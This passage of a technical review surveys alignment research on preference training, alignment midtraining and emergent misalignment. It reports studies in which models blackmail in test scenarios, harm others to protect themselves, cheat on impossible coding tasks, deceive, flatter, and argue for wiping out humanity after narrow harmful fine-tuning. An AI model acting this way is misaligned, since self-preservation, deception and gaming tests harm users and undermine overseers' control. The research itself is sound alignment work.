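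In a March 2026 post, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers used the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose well, another on as many tokens about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

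On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. OpenAI reports that effects near the documents' subject tended to disappear after reasoning training. On tests further from that subject, the models no longer ranked in that order. The model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on five of seven chat evaluations. On a test of concern for human welfare, the model that had read about bad AIs did better. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which covered covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems.

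On the chat evaluations, models that had read either set of documents scored at least as well as those that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, their model that had read about misaligned AIs gave fewer misaligned answers than the model without extra documents.

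### Documents and chat examples in Gemini

In another informal research update, Google DeepMind describes trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of desirable traits through both documents and chat examples. The documents, written as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, described a world in which Gemini had these traits. The chat examples showed an assistant acting on the traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the chat responses with the relevant trait in its instructions, and the team removed those instructions before training.

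The team tested whether the model would confirm a user's delusions, break rules under pressure to perform, harm others to protect itself, or abandon a trait during five turns of persistent questioning. Chat fine-tuning improved the results on all these tests. Training on the documents improved most of them and often added to the benefit of the chat examples. The documents had their clearest effect when models were asked to list important values. Models trained on the documents named the intended traits much more often than models with chat fine-tuning alone. But early versions that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation.

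The documents were also hard to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of ability. It suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped, since training on documents can otherwise erase chat skills. The chat data caused problems too. In one early version, the examples showed the model asking for clarification when a request was unclear, and the trained model did so even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set as a whole fit both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask".

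The team also replaced SFT with a bounded version of DPO, after ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses less likely instead of making the preferred ones more likely. This sometimes gave slightly better results than SFT, but training was harder to keep stable.

### Why the results differ

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used documents that linked good outcomes to concern for animals.

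| Project | What the documents describe | Later training | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | the model's spec and the reasons for it | demonstrations of the spec | large fall in agentic misalignment |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | general chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | large fall in blackmail, and gains that lasted |
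| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing the traits | demonstrations of the traits, with ordinary chat data | improvement on most tests |
| OpenAI | fictional AIs choosing well or badly | reasoning tasks, no safety data | no consistent effect far from the documents |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | concern for animals as good practice | unrelated instructions | large at first, then gone |

Later training is the most plausible explanation, since the effects lasted where it demonstrated or rewarded similar values and faded where it did not address them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured the fading directly. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, a Llama model trained on the documents scored 77 per cent, and one trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40 per cent. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 both were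 about 52 per cent. The first comparison is uneven because the document model had seen far more text about animals, but that makes the loss of its lead more striking.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their documents had less lasting influence than those of Tice and colleagues because the model they trained could already follow instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues also started from such models in their agentic tests. To separate these factors, a developer could train a model on the documents from Li and colleagues and then apply OpenAI's reasoning training, with and without demonstrations of the spec.

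The type of document may also matter. OpenAI's model read about fictional AIs with names such as Astra, and would have had to treat their choices as evidence about its own. Documents about a named model's own values don't require that step. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI also reduced misalignment in Claude. That result also makes it less likely that OpenAI used too few documents, one of the explanations in its post.

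Differences between models could account for some of the disagreement. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to change which traits generalised from later training in a 120-billion-parameter model, but the result did not hold robustly in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters.

The results look further apart than they are because the experiments used different evaluations. In the agentic experiment by Li and colleagues, the spec discussed self-preservation, which the test measured in a format new to the model. OpenAI's seven chat evaluations included a blackmail scenario from the same earlier research. It was the only one on which the model that had read about good AIs clearly did better than the model that had read about bad ones.

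## How the mixture of preference data settles ties

A developer who doesn't want the starting model to settle a tie can add comparisons that settle it. In the two-feature example, these are pairs in which one response is more honest and the other more agreeable. Suppose they make up a share s of the data, and annotators prefer the honest response in 70 per cent of them. The average loss is then lowest when

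w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 and w₁ − w₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847

which gives w₁ = 1.117 and w₂ = 0.270, whatever the share s, as long as it is above zero.

In a finite run, however, the share s of conflict pairs matters. Gradient descent with small steps changes the sum w₁ + w₂ at a rate proportional to (1 − s)(0.8 − σ(w₁ + w₂)), and the difference w₁ − w₂ at a rate proportional to s(0.7 − σ(w₁ − w₂)). The table shows how often the model favours the honest response in a conflict pair after a fixed amount of training. This is the amount that brings the sum 90 per cent of the way from 0 to its best fit when 1 per cent of the pairs are conflict pairs.

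| Share of conflict pairs | Start (0, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Either start, unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 27% | no change |
| 1% | 51% | 28% | 70% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 61% | 70% |

It is hard to tell from the loss that the model has hardly learned from the rare pairs. When conflict pairs make up 1 per cent of the data, the remaining error on them adds less than 0.001 to an average loss of about 0.5 for the model that started from (0, 0). Having so few conflict pairs also makes the estimate of the difference imprecise. Only 100 of 10,000 pairs would be conflict pairs, so the standard error would be 0.22 for the difference, compared with 0.025 for the sum.

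### Pairs on which fitted models disagree

Typical pairs can't separate the weights (1.386, 0) from (0, 1.386), so even ten thousand more of them would leave the odds between the two unchanged. On a conflict pair, the first weights predict an 80 per cent chance that the honest response is preferred, and the second predict 20 per cent. If a developer starts out considering the two equally likely, and four of five labels on conflict pairs favour honesty, the odds become 4³, or 64 to 1, in favour of the first.

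Disagreement between models differs from uncertainty within one model. If two responses are equally good, every fitted model may predict an even split, in which case the label won't favour any of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs with nearly equal rewards as the most ambiguous. This method would select the conflict pair using a model with weights (0.693, 0.693), which predicts a 50 per cent split. A model with weights (0, 1.386) predicts that annotators will choose the agreeable response 80 per cent of the time, so the method might pass over the pair.

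*ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a criterion closer to disagreement. For each candidate pair, it takes the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards, and gives the pair a higher score the more this difference lies in directions that earlier pairs left uncertain. In the two-feature example, the gradient difference is (1, 1) for a typical pair and (1, −1) for a conflict pair. After 100 typical pairs, a standard version of this score is 0.10 for another typical pair and 1.41 for a conflict pair.

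The evidence that such selection improves language models is mixed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of small reward models to choose two answers for a judge model to compare. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the resulting pairs. Random pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, while the pairs the ensemble was most uncertain about raised it by only 1.6. Two methods that selected pairs with large predicted gaps in quality raised it by 12.0 and 12.7 points, and needed as little as a sixth of the data to match other methods. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead reports gains from selecting difficult pairs.

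In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found that active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection when models of up to 7 billion parameters generated their own pairs during DPO. Active selection also made each cycle about 20 times slower. Their method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, so it did not look for disagreement between models.

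Neither of these two experiments tested expressed values. The benchmarks in *ActiveUltraFeedback* covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, where a model may learn most from a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer. A pair that determines how a model ranks honesty against kindness may not improve any of those scores. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that selecting uncertain pairs will improve a model generally.

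The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also shared one frozen language model, and only the small networks on top of it differed. Its members could therefore all rely on agreeableness, in which case the method would not select the conflict pair. The company in the example of the fiancé's debts could avoid this by writing prompts in which candour would break a promise, but only if someone thought of that conflict. Comparing models trained from different starting models might reveal conflicts that nobody had thought of.

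### Pair counts when the policy cannot match the reward

In the two-feature example, the share of conflict pairs affects only speed and precision, because one set of weights fits both kinds of pair. When no setting of the policy's parameters fits every kind, the counts change the optimum itself. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ:

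π(y₁, y₂, y₃) = ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ) / ( 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ) )

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ favours y₁, and lowering it favours y₂, the best response. The three kinds of pair call for different values of βθ:

| Pair | Difference in implicit reward | True difference | Value of βθ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | 2βθ | −1 | −0.5 |
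| y₁ and y₃ | βθ | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ and y₃ | −βθ | 2 | −2 |

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO returns a compromise in which each kind of pair counts in proportion to its frequency. If n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ are the numbers of pairs, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that training raises θ, and so moves away from the best response, whenever

n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃

With β = 1 and unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the results are:

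| Shares of pairs (y₁y₂, y₁y₃, y₂y₃) | Final policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| before training | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| one third each | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | (0.19, 0.50, 0.31) | 1.19 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | (0.44, 0.24, 0.32) | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, most labels show y₁ beating y₃. This policy can raise y₁ relative to y₃ only by lowering y₂, the best response, so DPO leaves the policy worse than it started. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ regardless of the counts. The reference policy covers all three responses equally, so good coverage does not prevent the failure.

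A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but it must assign probabilities to far more combinations of prompt and response, so Gopalan and colleagues expect some mismatch in practice. Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an adjustable offset that can account for the part of the reward the policy can't represent. After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO and 25.4 per cent before either. The gain is consistent with their explanation, though the extra variables might help for other reasons.

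### How the sampling of responses moves the optimum

Even a policy that can represent any distribution may depend on which responses annotators see. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this for IPO, whose optimum has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w(y)/τ )

Here w(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Changing that distribution can change w(y), even if no annotator changes their mind about any pair of responses.

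In the earlier case, annotators prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. Comparisons with C therefore raise w more for B than for A. If the three responses are sampled equally often, w is 0.593 for B and 0.567 for A, so with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO makes B 1.3 times as likely as A. If C makes up only 10 per cent of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, IPO makes A 1.9 times as likely as B. B becomes the more likely of the two when C's share passes 26 per cent.

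When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, such reversals cannot happen and sampling does not affect the DPO optimum. Sampling still affects how strongly IPO favours the better response. Suppose response A has a reward of 1, response B has a reward of 0, and a long tail of poor responses each have a reward of −5. A and B both beat the tail nearly every time, so comparisons with the tail barely distinguish them. With τ = 0.1, IPO makes A 1.09 times as likely as B if the tail supplies 98 per cent of the samples, and 3.2 times as likely if it supplies half. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling more of the better responses widens these gaps.

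*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimum for DPO without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The optimum multiplies π_ref(y) by r(y)^(1/β), where r(y) is y's frequency among chosen responses divided by its frequency among rejected ones. A response compared mostly with weak responses would have a high r(y). The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent, which is rarely true, since whether annotators choose a response depends on the one it is paired with.

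Repeated rounds of training can turn a small majority among annotators into a near-certain choice by the policy. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time. One round of IPO with τ = 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds of choosing A by e^0.5, or 1.65. If the developer keeps the original reference policy, further rounds give the same odds. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, ten rounds turn even odds into 148 to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that fully replacing the reference each round eventually puts all the probability on the top response when preferences have a consistent order. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can oscillate instead. Their simulations used preferences built from a public dataset of human ratings and showed both patterns, but the policies were tables of four probabilities rather than language models.

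### Pooled annotators

When sampling is uniform, w(y) is the Borda count from voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to labels pooled from many people ranks responses by this count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 40 per cent give B a utility of 10 and A a utility of 0. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. B has the higher average utility, 4 compared with 0.6 for A, but the labels don't show this because they record only which response each person prefers, not by how much.

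The result depends on people choosing without noise. If each person instead follows a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, members of the majority choose A only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always choose B. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled reward ranks B first. Noise can therefore reveal something about how strong people's preferences are, but not everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without noise, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

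Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility pooling can lose when choices are noisy. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number b sets how sharply choices follow them. With one comparison per person, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility exceeds the policy's by a factor of about

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

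At b = 5, where someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, the factor is 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that seeks a policy no other permitted policy would beat in comparisons, attains this bound. For RLHF and DPO, the worst case is at least about twice as bad for large b. With a limit on KL divergence, their worst case grows at least exponentially in b or is unbounded, depending on how the pairs are sampled.

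A developer who knows something about users can avoid part of the loss by training a policy that responds differently to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffees gave on average 1.08 times as much utility as their policy and 1.28 times as much as Nash learning. Tastes in coffee are much simpler than moral views, and the method requires the policy to know which groups a user belongs to.

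Pooling can also mix labels collected under different instructions, as it does with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7 per cent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. They also trained a model that predicts a range of rewards for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom of that range reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, but accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower than the ordinary combined model's.

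Minority labels may have little effect on a single policy. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO on mixed opinions widened the reward margins on the majority's pairs, while the margins on the minority's pairs became more negative. The OpinionQA experiments showed a similar amplification of majority answers.

### Structure, length, jargon and vagueness

Most pairs in common datasets differ little in stance but do differ in style, and small imbalances in style can determine what a reward model favours. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined four reward models trained on the Skywork data. For each of five features, they used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 questions so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. They then asked three people which version they preferred.

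Skew is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its preference differs from that of most of the human judges. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. A high skew is not in itself an error. Miscalibration for structure was only about 15 per cent, because people usually preferred the structured version too.

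In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between the amount of a feature and the models' preferences was +0.36, averaged across the features, compared with −0.12 for people's preferences. The researchers infer that training amplifies slight imbalances in the data. However, the imbalance for jargon is very small, and they did not retrain the models on balanced data, so tendencies inherited from the starting models could also contribute.

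The researchers added tie-breaking pairs by taking pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewriting the rejected response to include it, and keeping the original label. Quality and the feature now favoured different responses, as honesty and agreeableness do in a conflict pair. Further training on these pairs lowered miscalibration by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but raised it from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The models had not previously overvalued structure or sycophancy relative to people, and every added label opposed the feature, so the new pairs pushed the models too far against both.

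### Correcting one bias at a time

Removing one unwanted feature can leave a tie among the others. If quality, length and confidence always vary together in the pairs, the labels determine only the sum of their three weights. If a developer forces the weight on length to zero and refits the model, the labels still don't determine how to divide that sum between quality and confidence.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed a related problem in a policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token, and used four seeds at each of three penalty strengths. Average length fell, as intended, from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56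 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Part of it may have a simpler explanation, since leaving out hedges and qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer. Under either explanation, the developer has replaced one fault with another, and the model would still pass a test that measured only length.

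They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the developer knows the true reward. In their construction, only the reference policy changes, while the reward model, the correction and the test responses stay the same. The optimised policy improves in some cases and gets worse in others, because it produces responses that the test set does not represent. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising policies against the corrected reward from at least two reference policies, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses.

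## Why fine-tuning often prefers a broad disposition to a narrow rule

When two policies fit the preference data equally well, developers can add pairs that distinguish them only if they know that both fit. Otherwise, training may produce either a broad disposition ("be candid") or a narrower rule ("be candid unless you gave your word"). Experiments with harmful training data suggest that the broad disposition is often easier to learn.

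The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The rule "write insecure code when asked for code" fits those examples perfectly, yet the model also suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. This broad misalignment largely disappeared when the requests included a teaching purpose for the insecure code, so the vulnerable code alone does not explain it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misalignment was 20 per cent on eight questions selected after the fact and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

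Most of these results come from SFT on harmful answers, with no rejected alternatives. They are relevant to preference training because there, too, both a broad rule and a narrow one fit all the examples. They are weaker evidence about how broadly a model would generalize a value under a preference loss, since the loss is different and few preference datasets are uniformly harmful.

### Efficiency and stability

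In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why training favours the broad solution. They showed that a model can learn a narrow solution with a KL penalty, according to Puri and Prakash (2026) in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. The broad solution, however, is more efficient, because it reaches a lower loss for the same parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the weights), and more stable, because it withstands perturbation better.

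A model with two weights shows how both can arise. Let u be the weight on a disposition to give harmful advice on any subject, and v the weight on a rule that applies only to medical questions. Suppose the starting model already represents the disposition twice as strongly as the rule. Training then changes the log-odds of harmful over sound advice by

2u + v on medical questions, and 2u on all others

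All the training examples are medical. Suppose that fitting them requires a change of 5.

| Solution | u | v | Norm, √(u² + v²) | Change on medical questions | Change on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule only | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Broad disposition only | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |

The broad solution is more efficient because it needs half the norm of the narrow one. It is also more stable under perturbations proportional to the norm. Adding random noise to each weight, with a size of 10 per cent of the solution's norm, typically shifts the medical log-odds by 1.1 under the narrow solution and by 0.56 under the broad one. Gradient descent finds a mixture of the two solutions, in which four fifths of what the model learns about medicine carries over to everything else.

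A KL penalty on non-medical questions raises the loss when the model's answers to them change. If it is strong enough, it holds u near zero and leaves only the narrow rule. Removing it lets the broad disposition return, because the training examples all favor harmful answers and the loss keeps falling as the medical log-odds rise. Each further point of log-odds on medical questions then adds 0.8 on the others. This agrees with the account of the same work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the narrow solution is fragile and that a little training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

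### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce a simple function when several fit the data. "Give harmful advice" is simpler than "give harmful advice if the question is medical", because the second rule adds a condition that the examples never test. "Be candid" is simpler than "be candid unless you gave your word" for the same reason.

The problem with this explanation is that simplicity depends on how one measures it. The broad rule is always simpler when measured by the length of the sentence stating it, but when measured by the norm of the weight change, it is simpler only because the starting model represents the disposition strongly. If the model in the example represented the medical rule twice as strongly as the disposition, gradient descent would carry over one fifth of the change instead of four fifths. A bias towards small weight changes is therefore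 also a bias towards whatever pretraining has made easy to change, and could produce a narrow rule in a model with different features.

### The search for alternative minima

If the narrow solution exists, training differently might find it without a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Their schedules lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or cycled it up and down. They hoped one run would learn the financial advice as well as the others but behave better elsewhere.

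Their measure considers pairs of runs in which one has both the lower training loss and the higher alignment score, and reports the largest gap in score. The gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the usual 24 questions, but it shrank with more questions, to about 4 points on 200 general questions and 1.5 to 2.1 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Most of the apparent success on the 24 questions was probably chance, because the largest of many differences between noisy scores will be large. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to behave worse.

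The researchers conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce broad misalignment. The search used one model, one dataset and only LoRA, and every run started from the same weights and minimised the same loss. No schedule would change the ratio of u to v in the two-weight example under ordinary gradient descent, so varying the schedule may be a weak way to look for the narrow solution.

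### Personas already in the model

A popular explanation is that the model learns during pretraining to represent different kinds of speaker, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthens its representation of a malicious one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once after instructions that described the speaker as cautious, and recorded the difference in internal activations. Across four unrelated domains, the directions of these differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

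Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. These results are strong evidence that the directions help cause broad misalignment. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate a component that causes only the broad misalignment. All the measurements come from one instruction-tuned model, so they do not show that pretraining created the directions.

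*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) connects the explanation to pretraining text. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

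### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They measured the distance, in the starting model's activations, between each of 822 user prompts and the centre of the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A persona that took over completely should not produce this pattern. In a separate comparison on four models trained on insecure code, the correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 when the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil.

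The format of the data also affected how often models became misaligned. When medical advice was rewritten as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions had on average about half the effect of the advice versions. The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between datasets. In one Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

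Distance is also an imperfect explanation. For the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset did not have this confound. And distance did not predict the effect of paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens to it.

The distance account is compatible with efficiency. In the two-weight example, the disposition is equally strong on every non-medical question. In a real model, its strength could vary with the prompt. Training on medicine would then change answers most on prompts that the starting model represents similarly to the medical ones, as the kernel in the earlier derivation predicts.

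### Overtraining and lost safety training

Schreiber and Goldstein propose that misalignment spreads because training goes on too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls in both runs. In the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93 per cent of the learning on the coding task, though two of these runs lost 13 and 25 per cent.

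Late onset does not require a separate mechanism. Suppose that, before training, the log-odds of harmful advice in the two-weight example are −2 on medical questions and −8 on others:

| Change in medical log-odds | Harmful answers, medical | Harmful answers, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 95% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 17% |

The broad disposition grows from the first step, but it rarely shows in the answers until the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. Early stopping would work in this case by ending training before the disposition becomes visible, but the model would still be closer to misalignment than it was at the start.

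Fine-tuning can also erase earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so harmful content cannot be the whole explanation.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training settings, so the results cannot show which is right. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Some models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed considerably in which kinds they showed. Broad misalignment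 is therefore not uniform, and an explanation of the overall rate may not explain why one model became deceptive and another abusive.

### Harmful preferences in reward models and DPO

Puri and Prakash tested preference training more directly. They wrote 1,000 pairs of medical answers and 1,000 pairs of financial answers, each with one sound and one harmful answer, and labelled the harmful answer as preferred. They used each set to train reward models and, separately, the instruction-tuned language models on which those reward models were built. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight domains, about an eighth of them from the training domain. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer.

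| Model | Llama, medical pairs | Llama, financial pairs | Qwen, medical pairs | Qwen, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| After SFT on the harmful answers | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| After DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model after training | 87.6% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

Before this training, the reward models favoured the harmful answer in 0 per cent of pairs. (Elsewhere the paper gives 97.6 per cent for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs.) As a control, the researchers trained the Llama reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it favoured harmful advice in only 9.5 per cent of test pairs. Learning a narrow preference was therefore not enough to cause the reversal.

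The spread was limited even in the reward models. On pairs written for the eight questions from the original research, the Llama model trained on medical pairs favoured the harmful answer 17 per cent of the time, and the one trained on financial pairs did so 37 per cent of the time. The rates were far higher for a question about a troublesome husband (69 and 90 per cent) than for one about what the model would do as ruler of the world (1 and 18 per cent). The husband question is much closer to ordinary advice, which fits the account based on distance.

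DPO spread the preference less than reward-model training did, and barely at all in Qwen. We would expect this from the earlier comparison of implicit and explicit reward models, since DPO ties a preference more closely to particular wording. But the two measurements are not quite alike, because the reward model returns a score, while the researchers judged the language models by the average log-probability per token of each answer.

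A model's preferences can also shift without the change showing in what it writes. None of 800 answers from the DPO models was misaligned, compared with 1.2 to 8 per cent after SFT. Training a policy against one of the altered reward models might produce a larger effect, but Puri and Prakash did not test this. The shift would also have been hard to spot on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the two altered Llama reward models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored the original Qwen reward model.

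### How training on one value changes others

Harmful data is an extreme case. In their work on value representations, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how training on each of 49 ordinary values affected a wider set of 66, all from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For DPO, they selected 4,000 pairs per value from public preference datasets in which one response clearly fitted the value better. For SFT, they generated responses that expressed the value.

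The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the rate at which a model follows value v₂ before training on v₁, and a′ the rate afterwards. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

If training on candour raises a model's adherence to fairness from 40 to 70 per cent, G is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, because training has closed half the remaining gap. If adherence instead falls to 30 per cent, G is −0.25. Calculating G for every combination gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns for each base model and training method.

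Similarities between values in a model's activations predicted these tables with a correlation of 0.45, while similarities between written descriptions of the values were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Two values with unrelated descriptions can therefore change together, and a developer who reads only the descriptions will miss it.

A correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in rank. The method treats the similarity between candour and kindness as the same in both directions, although training on candour might affect kindness more than the reverse. This symmetry limits the method only slightly, since the researchers calculated that a perfect symmetric predictor would reach 0.89.

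These results suggest that the bias is partly predictable. It may also be partly shared across models, since the similarities correlated at 0.84 between them. If candour lies close to thoroughness in one model, it probably does in another, and training on candour may tend to strengthen thoroughness in both.

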